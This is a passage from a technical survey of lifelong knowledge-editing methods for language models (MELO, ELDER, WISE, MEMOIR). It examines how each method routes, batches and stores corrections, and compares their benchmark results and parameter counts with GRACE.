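Clustering shortens the search. Comparing an input with every key takes $N$ distance calculations for $N$ edits, while MELO needs one for each of its $C$ clusters and one for each key in the cluster it selects. As with GRACE's keys, each different answer needs at least one cluster, so the saving depends on how often answers recur. Yu and colleagues ran further tests on a stream of 5,000 question edits with 907 different answers. A search there takes at best a little over 900 comparisons instead of 5,000, but clustering saves almost nothing with the biographies.

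Even at best, a shorter search matters little at this scale, because GRACE's slowdown did not increase as the number of keys grew to about 4,500. It would become useful with a much larger memory, or on hardware that cannot compare an input with all the keys in parallel.

Clustering doesn't reduce the number of stored keys. GRACE reduced 1,000 question edits to 137 keys by merging edits, which discards their exact positions. MELO needs those positions for its second stage, so it keeps a key for every edit except those deleted because of a conflict. It also stores a centre for each cluster, which is the same length as a key.

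The saving in adapter parameters comes from batching. Yu and colleagues count four adapted layers in T5-Small and 1,000 edits in 10 batches of 100, with rank 2 for each batch. The total rank is 20, and each adapted matrix connects vectors of 1,024 and 512 numbers, so the adapters have

$$4 \times (10 \times 2) \times (1{,}024 + 512) = 122{,}880$$

parameters. This is about 123 per edit, or 0.2% of the model.

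If the same 1,000 edits arrive singly and each needs its own block, the calculation becomes

$$4 \times (1{,}000 \times 2) \times (1{,}024 + 512) = 12{,}288{,}000$$

The total is a hundred times larger and equals about a fifth of the whole model. The four original matrices have 2.1 million parameters combined, so their corrections would take up nearly six times as much space. Reducing the rank to 1 would halve the total to 6.1 million.

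The figure of 122,880 covers only the adapters and not the keys, which matters for any comparison with GRACE. Even if each key has just 512 numbers, the width of T5-Small's hidden state, 1,000 keys contain 512,000 numbers, more than four times as many as the adapters.

Batching also delays corrections. An operator who fills each block with 100 edits has to wait for 100 reported errors, and the model keeps making them in the meantime. Training sooner on a smaller batch fixes the errors earlier but uses up a whole block. The wait may be acceptable for a system that collects corrections during the day and applies them at night. For an urgent correction, the second calculation is closer to what MELO requires.

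### Results on the three streams

Yu and colleagues tested MELO on the same three streams as GRACE. The table has the same columns as GRACE's results table, plus one for the biography sentences that were accurate from the start. Lower is better for the biography scores, which are perplexities, and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | Questions: unrelated | Questions: edits | Court: unrelated | Court: edits | Biographies: unrelated | Biographies: edits | Biographies: accurate sentences |
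|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 15.84 | 7.14 | 10.0 |
| MELO | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 17.45 | 1.04 | 2.66 |

MELO and GRACE perform similarly on the questions. MELO matches the unedited model on unrelated questions and scores two points higher than GRACE on past edits.

MELO and GRACE differ more clearly on the court documents. On the original test data, MELO lost only three points of accuracy, or about 27 documents, while GRACE lost 18 points. MELO also kept more of its edits. Much of GRACE's loss was therefore avoidable, even though the test contains old and new cases that look alike but need different topics. MELO probably did better partly because its adapters still respond to the input, so a false match does not always produce a wrong topic. Its matching may also be stricter,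 since its clusters start with a radius of 0.1 while GRACE started at 1.0, but distances at different layers are not directly comparable. The results do not show how much each factor contributed.

The largest gain is on the corrected biographies. A perplexity of 1.04 means that the model gives each token of a corrected sentence an average probability of about 96%, compared with 14% for GRACE, so the adapters have practically memorized the sentences. This fits the suggestion in *WISE* that one vector has too few trainable numbers for long texts. An adapter can also correct the computation for every token instead of relying on a single vector for the whole sentence.

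The other two biography scores show that these adapters also act outside the edits. On ordinary web text, perplexity rose from 15.98 to 17.45, a small loss that GRACE avoided. On the accurate sentences, it fell from 8.7 to 2.66, although the aim was to leave these sentences unchanged, which would have kept the score at 8.7. The sentences come from the same biographies as the edits, so their hidden states probably fall inside clusters made for neighbouring sentences. The adapters happened to make these true sentences more probable, but they could do harm on other inputs that fall inside a cluster by mistake.

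### Editing speed

On T5-Small, Yu and colleagues measured 2,464 edits per minute for MELO and 47.55 for GRACE, making MELO about 52 times as fast. They ran all of MELO's edits on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Batching accounts for this advantage too. At 2,464 edits per minute, MELO takes about 2.4 seconds to train on a batch of 100 edits, while GRACE takes about 1.3 seconds to train on one. If a batch of one took MELO just as long, it would make only 25 edits per minute. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because a smaller batch needs less computation, but the fiftyfold advantage would disappear.

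GRACE's time in this comparison is also surprisingly long, since Hartvigsen and colleagues reported 0.13 seconds per edit on GPT2-XL, a model about 25 times the size of T5-Small. Differences in hardware, early-stopping rules or what each team timed could explain the gap. The ratio of 52 is therefore specific to this setup and probably overstates how much faster MELO is in general.

### Larger clusters lose more edits

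Yu and colleagues tested initial radii of 50, 75 and 100 on the stream of 5,000 question edits to T5-Small. They counted the clusters, the conflicts and the edits deleted because of conflicts.

A larger radius $R_0$ produced fewer clusters, but more conflicts and more forgotten edits. A new edit interacts with an existing cluster when $d \le R_i + R_0$, so raising $R_0$ brings more edits within range of existing clusters. An edit with the same answer as the cluster joins it instead of starting a new one. A different answer causes a conflict, which shrinks the cluster's radius and can leave some of its keys outside. The more keys a cluster has gathered over a wide area, the more it can lose this way.

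A smaller radius avoids most of these losses but, as in GRACE, misses more rephrasings. The radius also has no common scale. MELO's released settings range from 0.1 for court documents to 75 for questions, while GRACE used 0.5 for the same kind of questions.

Expansion can also cause trouble without any conflict, because each new key moves the cluster's centre. An input near the edge may then fall outside the radius or closer to another cluster. This is semantic drift. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that, on SCOTUS, wrongly matched adapters increased and accuracy fell as MELO's centres were updated more often.

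## ELDER: a fixed pool of adapters and a router

GRACE and MELO both draw hard borders around what they store. In the MELO example with cluster centres at 0.75 and 2.4, the border lies halfway, at 1.575. An input with a hidden state of 1.57 activates the block trained on answer A, while an almost identical input at 1.58 activates the block for answer B. *Enhance Lifelong Model Editing with Continuous Data-Adapter Association* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor results on rephrased questions to such borders. People set the distance measure and the radius by hand, so the borders are often in the wrong place, and a slight change of wording can activate a completely different adapter.

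ELDER keeps a fixed pool of LoRA adapters that all edits share, with no clusters, and a router learns how to mix the adapters for each input. Inputs with similar meanings should get similar mixtures, so a small change of wording should change the correction only a little. Adding edits means retraining the same pool and router, so the number of trainable parameters stays constant. The AAAI version, *ELDER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares the method with eight others.

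### Mixing two adapters in each layer

ELDER attaches its adapters to one feed-forward matrix in each of several neighbouring layers. The main experiments use six layers with $N = 4$ adapters each, so the pool has 24 adapters, all of rank 8. Every layer also has its own router, a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per adapter. The router multiplies this matrix by a query vector $x$, the hidden state of the input's last token, and converts the result into scores:

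$$s(x) = \text{softmax}(W_r\, x)$$

The softmax function makes the four scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. ELDER selects the $k = 2$ adapters with the highest scores and adds their weighted sum to the frozen matrix $W_0$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected adapters, $v$ the vector that enters the matrix and $b$ the layer's bias, then

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} s_i(x)\, B_i A_i, \qquad y = W_0 v + \Delta W v + b$$

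The vector $v$ differs from token to token, but $x$ is the same for the whole input, so every token goes through the same mixture. In many mixture-of-experts language models, a router chooses among parallel modules separately for each token. Li and colleagues route the whole input at once because all the tokens of an edit express a single piece of knowledge.

Suppose the scores in one layer are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. ELDER applies adapter 1 at a weight of 0.45 and adapter 2 at 0.30, and ignores the other two. A rephrasing of the input with scores of 0.42, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.10 gets the same adapters in nearly the same proportions.

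The mixture is not perfectly smooth, because ELDER uses only the two adapters with the highest scores. If the scores are 0.45, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.04, a tiny change in them can make adapter 3 replace adapter 2, with a weight of about a quarter. ELDER therefore still has borders, but crossing one changes only part of the correction in one layer, whereas crossing one in MELO replaces the whole correction.

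### Random combinations as targets for the router

The ordinary training loss rewards the right answer and doesn't require two wordings of a question to use the same adapters. Li and colleagues add a guided loss for this purpose. Before training, they assign each edit a random combination of two adapters in each of the six layers. Edits with the same label get the same combination, and other edits get different ones. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of adapters assigned to an edit and $s_{i,j}$ is the score of adapter $j$ in layer $i$, the losses are

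$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = -\sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \log s_{i,j}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The guided loss falls as the scores of the assigned adapters rise. The scores in a layer add up to 1, so this loss is lowest when both assigned adapters score 0.5.

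An edit can be assigned any adapters, as long as different wordings of it share a target and different edits have different targets. The shared target teaches the router to treat the wordings alike, and the different targets should reduce interference between edits.

Four adapters allow six different pairs, so six layers allow

$$\binom{4}{2}^{6} = 6^6 = 46{,}656$$

combinations. That is plenty for thousands of edits, but different combinations still overlap heavily. Each edit uses half of the adapters in every layer, and two random combinations have six of their twelve adapters in common on average. Over 1,000 edits with random combinations, each adapter takes part in about 500.

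A later edit can therefore damage an earlier one in two ways. It retrains about half of the adapters that the earlier edit uses, and it changes the router, which may then choose a different mixture for the earlier question. Luo and colleagues object to ELDER because new edits can overwrite old ones when they share parameters.

### Deferral by comparing codes

The router selects two adapters per layer for any input, including one that has nothing to do with an edit. ELDER therefore needs a separate test for deferral. It writes the chosen combination as an allocation code of 24 bits, one for each adapter in the pool, with a 1 for each of the twelve selected adapters and a 0 for the rest. The system stores the code of every edit. When a new input arrives, it counts the positions in which the input's code $c$ differs from each stored code $c_i$, a measure known as the Hamming distance, and applies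 the rule

$$\text{use the adapters if } \min_i d_{\text{Ham}}(c, c_i) < \epsilon, \text{ otherwise use the original model}$$

with $\epsilon = 12$. To make this decision in a single pass, ELDER runs all six routers on the hidden state just below the first layer with adapters.

Li and colleagues chose codes over hidden states because the guided loss ties a code to the content of an edit and not to irrelevant features such as the input's format.

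Each code takes up only 3 bytes, so 1,000 edits need 3 kilobytes, while a single GRACE key consists of thousands of numbers in a model of LLaMA2's size. Unlike the adapter pool, the index of codes grows with the number of edits, but it can't exceed 140 kilobytes because the test needs only one copy of each of the 46,656 possible codes.

A threshold of 12 is generous. In any one layer, two random pairs of adapters are identical with probability 1/6, share one adapter with probability 4/6 and share none with probability 1/6. These cases add 0, 2 and 4 to the distance. The average is 2 per layer, or 12 over all six layers, which is exactly the threshold. Of the 46,656 possible codes, 13,236 lie at a distance of exactly 12 from any given code, and the rest divide evenly between nearer and further:

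$$P(d < 12) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{13{,}236}{46{,}656}\right) \approx 0.36$$

If unrelated inputs had random codes, each would have a 36% chance of matching any particular edit, and one match is enough to switch the adapters on. With ten randomly coded edits, only about 1% of such inputs would go to the original model. With a few dozen, every possible code would almost certainly be within range of some edit, so no input would go to the original model.

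The guided loss therefore works against the deferral test. It assigns random combinations, which spread evenly over the possible codes. If the router reproduced these combinations exactly for 1,000 edits, every input would go through the adapters. Deferral can work only if the edits' actual codes cluster in one part of the space and unrelated inputs get codes in another.

For example, if every edit uses adapters 1 and 2 in the same three of the six layers, an input that uses adapters 3 and 4 in those layers differs from every edit in at least 12 positions, so ELDER defers. The edits can then differ from each other only in the other three layers, which allow just 216 combinations. A compromise like this is plausible, because a $\lambda$ of 0.01 lets the router depart from its targets.

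Crowded codes make it hard to withdraw an edit. An operator can delete the edit's code, but the codes of other edits are probably close enough to keep the adapters switched on for the edited question.

To check whether the router separates edits from other inputs, Li and colleagues recorded the codes of five edits to LLaMA2-7B, their rephrasings and 20 unrelated questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They plotted the codes with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. Rephrasings had similar but not identical codes, and the unrelated questions lay clearly apart from all five groups. This supports the idea behind the test, but it covers only five of the 1,000 edits. t-SNE also distorts distances, so we can't tell from the plot whether the unrelated questions differ from every stored code in at least 12 positions.

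### Eight general tasks

Results on ordinary tasks are better evidence about deferral. Li and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B on eight standard tasks before and after 1,000 edits. The average score across both models and across edits from zsRE and CounterFact was 31.2 before editing and 31.1 after ELDER's edits. The table shows the scores on each task after the zsRE edits (higher is better).

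| Task | GPT2-XL: unedited | GPT2-XL: GRACE | GPT2-XL: ELDER | LLaMA2: unedited | LLaMA2: GRACE | LLaMA2: ELDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 51.8 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.2 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 24.5 |
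| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| MuTual (choosing a reply in a dialogue) | 19.9 | 19.9 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| SAMSum (summarizing chats) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| CoNLL03 (finding names in text) | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| SST2 (positive or negative sentiment) | 48.9 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 58.1 | 57.7 |

With the same edits, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which has neither a router nor deferral, reduced the average score from 32.1 to 6.0 on LLaMA2 and from 30.2 to 0.2 on GPT2-XL. ELDER's adapters learned those edits too, so its scores would likely have dropped noticeably if most of the task inputs had gone through them. The original model therefore probably handled most of these inputs.

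GRACE left all eight GPT2-XL scores unchanged, as expected if the original model handles every input. ELDER changed six of the eight, mostly by a point or less, so its adapters must have processed some of the inputs. On LLaMA2, ELDER lowered the score for finding names by a third, from 14.7 to 9.7. The average hides this loss because the sentiment score rose by 5 points. The sentiment score rose by a similar amount with GRACE, so the rise may have more to do with how the models were prompted or scored than with either editor.

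These three tasks are also insensitive to moderate damage. RTE and SST2 offer two choices and MuTual offers four, so random guessing would score about 50 on the first two and 25 on MuTual. Both unedited models score close to those levels, so they have little ability to lose. An edited model can still score far below chance if it stops giving valid answers, as ROME's near-zero scores show.

Li and colleagues also used general-task scores to choose the threshold from 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. A threshold of 0 would switch the adapters off for every input, while 24 would leave them on for almost every input. The edited model therefore kept its general-task scores partly because the threshold was tuned for them.

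CounterFact's locality questions about related subjects are closer to the content of an edit than any of the eight tasks. They would probably get codes near the edit's and go through the adapters. Li and colleagues report no results on these questions, so it is unknown how often ELDER answers them with another subject's correction.

### Results on edits and rephrasings

The next table gives reliability and generalization in percent after 1,000 edits. Defer is the simplified SERAC from GRACE's own tests.

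| Test set and model | Defer: reliability | Defer: generalization | GRACE: reliability | GRACE: generalization | ELDER: reliability | ELDER: generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, GPT2-XL | 53.0 | 44.8 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 96.1 |
| zsRE, LLaMA2-7B | 53.8 | 51.3 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 94.0 | 90.2 |
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 58.8 | 44.4 | 88.9 | 76.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| CounterFact, LLaMA2-7B | 68.8 | 57.8 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 95.1 | 90.8 |

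ELDER scores highest in every comparison, and its score drops only one to four points when the questions are rephrased. Its reliability is also high for a method in which edits share parameters. After 1,000 edits, 2.5% to 6% of the corrections had stopped working or had never worked.

The competing methods may have had unsuitable settings. GRACE scored 0.0 for generalization on zsRE, which suggests that its radius was too small to catch any rephrasing. Its reliability of 77.7% on CounterFact with LLaMA2 is also strangely low, since training one entry doesn't alter the others. MELO scored 70.8% for reliability and 66.4% for generalization on zsRE with GPT2-XL, but only 51.4% and 35.7% on CounterFact with LLaMA2. MELO's developers had reported far better retention on other models. Both methods need a well-chosen radius, but Li and colleagues say only that they adapted the original implementations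 to their models and data.

It is also unclear how many wordings of each question ELDER was trained on. Li and colleagues selected the first 1,000 edits with at least one rephrasing, then divided "the edits and their rephrasings into two groups", one for editing and one for testing generalization. The simplest reading is that ELDER was trained on the original questions and tested only on rephrasings. But Li and colleagues also describe assigning the same combination of adapters to semantically equivalent edits in the training data, which implies that the training edits included several wordings of some questions.

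On either reading, the test wordings were new to the model. The difference matters for anyone who has only one wording of each error. If the training data contained several wordings per edit, the guided loss had direct examples of wordings that should share a code. With only one, the router has to rely on different wordings having similar hidden states, and generalization might be lower. All the methods received the same data, so the ambiguity affects the size of ELDER's scores more than its lead over the others.

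Li and colleagues tested how much the guided loss contributes by removing it. On zsRE, generalization fell from 96.1% to 92.5% with GPT2-XL and from 90.2% to 87.2% with LLaMA2. On CounterFact, it fell from 91.3% to 87.6% with GPT2-XL and from 90.8% to 85.2% with LLaMA2. The loss evidently helps, but even without it, ELDER generalized better than every competing method in the two tables. Most of its strength on rephrasings must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from the shared adapters or from a deferral test that lets nearly every rephrasing through.

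They also replaced the guided loss with a load-balancing loss, which mixture-of-experts models commonly use to spread work evenly over their modules. Generalization on CounterFact dropped to 75.5% with GPT2-XL and 77.9% with LLaMA2, well below the results with no extra loss. Li and colleagues attribute this to small batches. ELDER trains on four edits at a time, so the router makes only eight adapter choices per layer in each batch, too few to show how evenly it uses the pool over the whole stream. Forcing an even spread within each batch can also send inputs that belong together to different adapters.

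### The size of the pool

Li and colleagues report 3.2 million trainable parameters for ELDER on GPT2-XL and 1.6 million on LLaMA2-7B. These figures are surprising, because LLaMA2's matrices are much larger and the rank and number of adapters are the same for both models. The adapted matrix connects vectors of 1,600 and 6,400 numbers in GPT2-XL, and of 11,008 and 4,096 numbers in LLaMA2. With six layers, four adapters per layer and rank 8, the adapters have

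$$6 \times 4 \times 8 \times (1{,}600 + 6{,}400) = 1{,}536{,}000$$

parameters in GPT2-XL and

$$6 \times 4 \times 8 \times (11{,}008 + 4{,}096) = 2{,}899{,}968$$

in LLaMA2. The routers add 38,400 parameters in GPT2-XL. In LLaMA2 they add 98,304 if they read a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, or 264,192 if they read the 11,008 numbers that enter the adapted matrix. The totals are about 1.6 million for GPT2-XL and 3.0 to 3.2 million for LLaMA2.

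The two published figures therefore appear to be swapped, assuming that the experiments used the stated settings. The settings for GPT2-XL are inconsistent, because the description mentions six layers but the module names listed beside it cover only five. Five layers would have about 1.3 million parameters, which is even further from 3.2 million.

The swap affects the comparison with GRACE, whose published figures are in the expected order. After 1,000 edits, GRACE has 6.4 million trainable parameters on GPT2-XL and 4.1 million on LLaMA2, because each edit stores one value of 6,400 or 4,096 numbers, respectively. According to the published table, ELDER needs half as many parameters as GRACE on GPT2-XL and about 40% as many on LLaMA2. If ELDER's two figures are exchanged, it needs a quarter as many on GPT2-XL and roughly three quarters as many on LLaMA2.

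ELDER therefore becomes smaller than GRACE after about 250 edits on GPT2-XL and after 730 to 770 on LLaMA2. This comparison counts only trainable parameters. GRACE also has to store its keys, and including them would make ELDER smaller after fewer edits, especially on LLaMA2 if each key has 11,008 numbers.

ELDER also edited faster than GRACE in these tests. On an NVIDIA A40 graphics card, ELDER took 1.82 seconds per edit on GPT2-XL and 2.12 on LLaMA2, while GRACE took 13.56 and 7.47. GRACE's time on GPT2-XL is about a hundred times what its developers measured, so much of the difference may come from the implementation or the stopping rule. After 1,000 edits with ELDER, the time per input rose only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.58 seconds on GPT2-XL and from 1.01 to 1.04 on LLaMA2.

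### From 1,000 to 4,000 edits

Li and colleagues extended the zsRE stream on LLaMA2 to 4,000 edits and averaged the results over five runs. They report that ELDER's reliability stayed high without added parameters, while GRACE's codebook kept growing. Reliability covers only the original wordings, though, and accuracy on rephrasings may drop earlier as the pool fills up. Putting adapters in more layers made ELDER more stable over long streams.

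An extra layer multiplies the number of possible combinations by six, but it also adds about half a million parameters on LLaMA2. The added parameters are probably more important, because they raise the limit on how much the adapters can learn, while the extra combinations raise the limit on how many edits can have their own code. The LLaMA2 pool has about 3,000 parameters per edit at 1,000 edits, but fewer than 800 at 4,000. GRACE adds 4,096 parameters with every new entry, however long the stream.

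A fixed pool must eventually run out of capacity. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LadderEdit* that in any editor of constant size, each new edit competes with earlier ones for limited capacity. When the pool runs out depends on what the edits are as well as how many there are, and both of ELDER's test sets consist of short factual answers. Luo and colleagues later tested ELDER on SCOTUS court documents, where it scored lower than MELO on both edited and unrelated documents.

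## WISE and MEMOIR: a side memory of fixed size

WISE also has a memory of fixed size, but it trains a full copy of one weight matrix instead of a pool of small adapters. In LLaMA2-7B the copy has 45 million parameters, about fifteen times as many as ELDER's pool. Researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba presented it at NeurIPS 2024. A year later, a team at EPFL presented MEMOIR, which trains a matrix of the same size but lets each edit use only some of its columns.

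### A copy of one matrix

WISE copies the second matrix of a single feed-forward block. Let $W$ be the original and $W'$ the copy, called the side memory. WISE trains every edit into $W'$ and leaves $W$ unchanged. Each new input passes through either $W$ or $W'$.

*WISE* places the copy in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. Layer 26 worked about as well. Layers 0, 1 and 31 did not work, and locality there fell as low as 0.096.

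To make an edit hold in different contexts, WISE trains on the question with ten openings, each a random sequence of ten tokens that the model generates. Without them, reliability after 1,000 edits dropped by 0.15 and generalization by 0.17.

### Routing by the size of the change

WISE has no keys to compare an input with. It measures how much the side memory would change the layer's output for that input. If $a(x)$ is the vector that enters the matrix, the routing score is

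$$\Delta(x) = \lVert (W' - W)\, a(x) \rVert_2$$

A fresh copy gives every input a score of zero. Training on an edit should raise the score of the edited question and leave other scores low, so WISE adds a margin loss to the ordinary loss on the answer. For an edited input $x_e$ and an unrelated input $x_i$, it is

$$L_a = \max(0, \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max(0, \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i)))$$

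with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$. The first term pushes unrelated scores below 5, the second pushes edited scores above 20, and the third asks for a gap of at least 10 between them. Suppose the edited question scores 12 and the unrelated one 6. The terms are then 1, 8 and 4. With these settings the third term only matters during training, because once the first two reach zero the gap is already 15.

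After each edit, WISE scores the edited question and keeps the lowest score so far as its threshold $\epsilon$. Inputs that score above $\epsilon$ go through the side memory, and all others go through the original matrix.

GRACE gives each key its own radius, but WISE uses one threshold for all edits, and that threshold can only fall. A single edit with a weak score lowers it, making the router more likely to send unrelated questions to the side memory. On LLaMA2 this did no visible harm. After 1,000 edits, almost all unrelated questions scored below 10, and the router still separated them from edits and rephrasings. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Fang and colleagues found that WISE's locality fell from 1.00 after 100 edits to 0.80 after 500 and 0.60 after 1,000. A falling threshold would produce this pattern, though they do not trace the cause.

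The score also depends on the weights that hold the answers, so every later edit changes the scores of earlier questions. *DKME* attributes much of the forgetting in memory-based editors to this kind of coupling between routing and storage. An experiment in *WISE* suggests that routing and storage compete. Removing the margin loss raised reliability after 1,000 edits from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79, but lowered locality from 1.00 to 0.72.

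Because WISE stores nothing separately for each edit, an operator can discard the whole side memory but can't withdraw a single correction.

### Shards and random masks

If all edits train all of $W'$, they soon overwrite one another. WISE therefore divides the stream into $k$ shards and gives each shard its own copy of the matrix, along with a random mask $M_i$ that marks a fraction $\rho$ of the weights as trainable. With learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g_i$, a training step is

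$$W'_i \leftarrow W'_i - \eta\,(M_i \odot g_i)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so weights outside the mask stay as they were. When all the shards are full, WISE merges the copies into one side memory.

The main experiments use two shards and $\rho = 0.2$. With 1,000 edits, the first 500 train a random fifth of the matrix, about 9 million weights, and the other 500 train a second random fifth. Since the masks are independent, they share $\rho^2 = 4\%$ of the matrix on average, or 1.8 million weights. About 64% of the side memory is in neither mask and never changes.

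WISE deliberately leaves this much of the matrix unused. It argues that a few edits spread over too many weights lead to overfitting, while too many edits in too few weights damage each other. With two shards, 0.2 was the best value of $\rho$ tested.

Training on the two shards may have changed a weight in opposite directions if both masks include it. WISE merges the shards' changes with an existing method, TIES, which discards small changes, chooses a direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In a test with two shards of 50 edits, this gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for a plain average. The WISE team attributes the difference to conflicts of direction, but part of it may simply be dilution. About eight in nine of the trained weights belong to only one mask, and a plain average halves their changes by mixing them with the untouched weights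 of the other copy.

One would expect shared weights to be purely harmful, but masks that overlapped at random did better than masks with no weights in common:

| Shards and mask size | Reliability: no overlap | Reliability: random overlap | Generalization: no overlap | Generalization: random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 shards, 30% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 shards, 50% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
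| 3 shards, 33% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5 shards, 20% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

These results are for 1,000 edits to LLaMA2-7B. According to *WISE*, the shared weights act as anchors that help the copies fit together, and the best settings had about 3% of the weights in all masks. The experiment doesn't isolate that mechanism, because the versions also differ in how much of the matrix they change. Five non-overlapping masks of 20% cover the whole matrix, while five random ones cover about 67% of it.

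Separate masks do not prevent interference. After merging, an edited question passes through the entire side memory, so changes from every shard affect it, including changes to weights that its own shard never trained. Within a shard, the masks offer no protection, because its 500 edits train the same weights one after another.

### From one edit to 3,000

The main tests apply zsRE edits one at a time. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA2-7B, WISE had a reliability of 0.77, a generalization of 0.72 and a locality of 1.00. GRACE had a higher reliability (0.93), but its generalization to rephrasings was only 0.08. Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation had a reliability of 0.76 and a generalization of 0.69, but its locality was 0.08. The side memory and its router therefore protect unrelated answers very well, but WISE retains the edits themselves only about as well as regularized fine-tuning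 does.

Longer texts fill the memory sooner. On the corrected biographies, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rose from 1.14 after 100 edits to 3.12 after 600, so the average probability of each correct token fell from about 88% to 32%.

The WISE team then extended the question stream to 3,000 edits. They also tested a variant, WISE-Retrieve, that keeps several side memories instead of merging everything into one. It calculates a routing score for each memory and uses the one with the highest score, provided that this score exceeds the threshold. The "perfect choice" columns show how the variant would do if it always picked the memory that holds the edit. *WISE* gives these figures for 2,000 and 3,000 edits, with locality at 1.00 throughout:

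| Edits to LLaMA2-7B | One memory: reliability | One memory: generalization | Several: reliability | Several: generalization | Perfect choice: reliability | Perfect choice: generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | – | – | – | – |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | – | – | – | – |
| 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
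| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The unedited model already scores 0.36 on these questions, so a reliability of 0.58 means most of the improvement from editing is gone. A score of 0.36 is surprisingly high for answers that are often false. The test probably gives credit for parts of an answer. The published failures include "Wime Kaurismäki" for Aki Kaurismäki and "Dutchian" for Persian, where the first piece is wrong and the rest is right. Such hybrids are typical of tests that supply the correct earlier tokens and score each next token separately.

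### Later edits share weights with earlier ones

The fall from 0.77 to 0.58 is to be expected from a memory of fixed size. If WISE draws a new 20% mask for every 500 edits, six masks cover about 74% of the matrix after 3,000 edits, and each further mask mostly covers weights that earlier edits depend on. Fang and colleagues also saw WISE decline in their test of up to 50,000 edits.

WISE acknowledges that one side memory has limited capacity. It argues from its experiments that a fifth of the matrix can hold at least 500 edits, and that new masks can take over once the old ones are full. But adding masks to the same matrix soon leads to the overlap just described.

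*WISE* also proposes WISE-Retrieve, which chooses among several memories for each question. If it always chose the right memory, reliability would barely fall between 2,000 and 3,000 edits, presumably because each memory holds a limited number of them. The actual router loses most of this advantage. At 3,000 edits it finds the right memory only about 60% of the time, and *WISE* names retrieval accuracy as the bottleneck. All the edits come from one dataset, and similar questions can produce high scores in several memories.

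The reliability figures fit this account. If 60% of questions reach the right memory and 75% of those get the right answer, those questions contribute 0.45 to the overall score. To reach the observed 0.61, the misrouted questions must score about 0.40. This is close to the unedited model's 0.36, so using the wrong side memory seems to be about as useful as making no edit.

When WISE trains a new memory, it can improve the router by replaying questions from earlier memories and lowering their scores. This raised retrieval accuracy to nearly 88% and edit success by about 8%, but it requires keeping the old edits as text.

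WISE-Retrieve does not have a fixed size either, since each additional memory adds 45 million parameters on LLaMA2-7B. The WISE team considers this growth slow enough for tens of thousands of edits and suggests merging some of the memories to save space, although some edits would then share a memory again.

### MEMOIR: a mask for each edit

MEMOIR starts with a matrix of zeros, $W_m$, the same size as the original matrix $W_0$. It adds the output of $W_m$ to the original output instead of choosing between two matrices:

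$$y = W_0\, a + W_m\,(m \odot a)$$

The binary mask $m$ keeps $k$ entries of the incoming vector $a$ and sets the rest to zero before the vector reaches the side memory. Each entry of $a$ multiplies one column of $W_m$, so an edit trains only the $k$ columns that its mask selects. In LLaMA-3-8B, $W_m$ has 14,336 columns and $k$ is 4,096.

WISE draws its masks at random, but MEMOIR derives them from the prompt. It averages $a$ over the prompt's tokens, subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, and finds the 4,096 largest entries. A fixed random permutation then maps their positions to columns of $W_m$. Similar prompts tend to have similar activations, so they get similar masks.

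*MEMOIR* compares this procedure, called TopHash, with simpler ones over 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3:

| How the mask selects columns | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| At random each time | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| At random, but fixed for each exact input | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Largest activations, no permutation | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Largest activations, then permutation (TopHash) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

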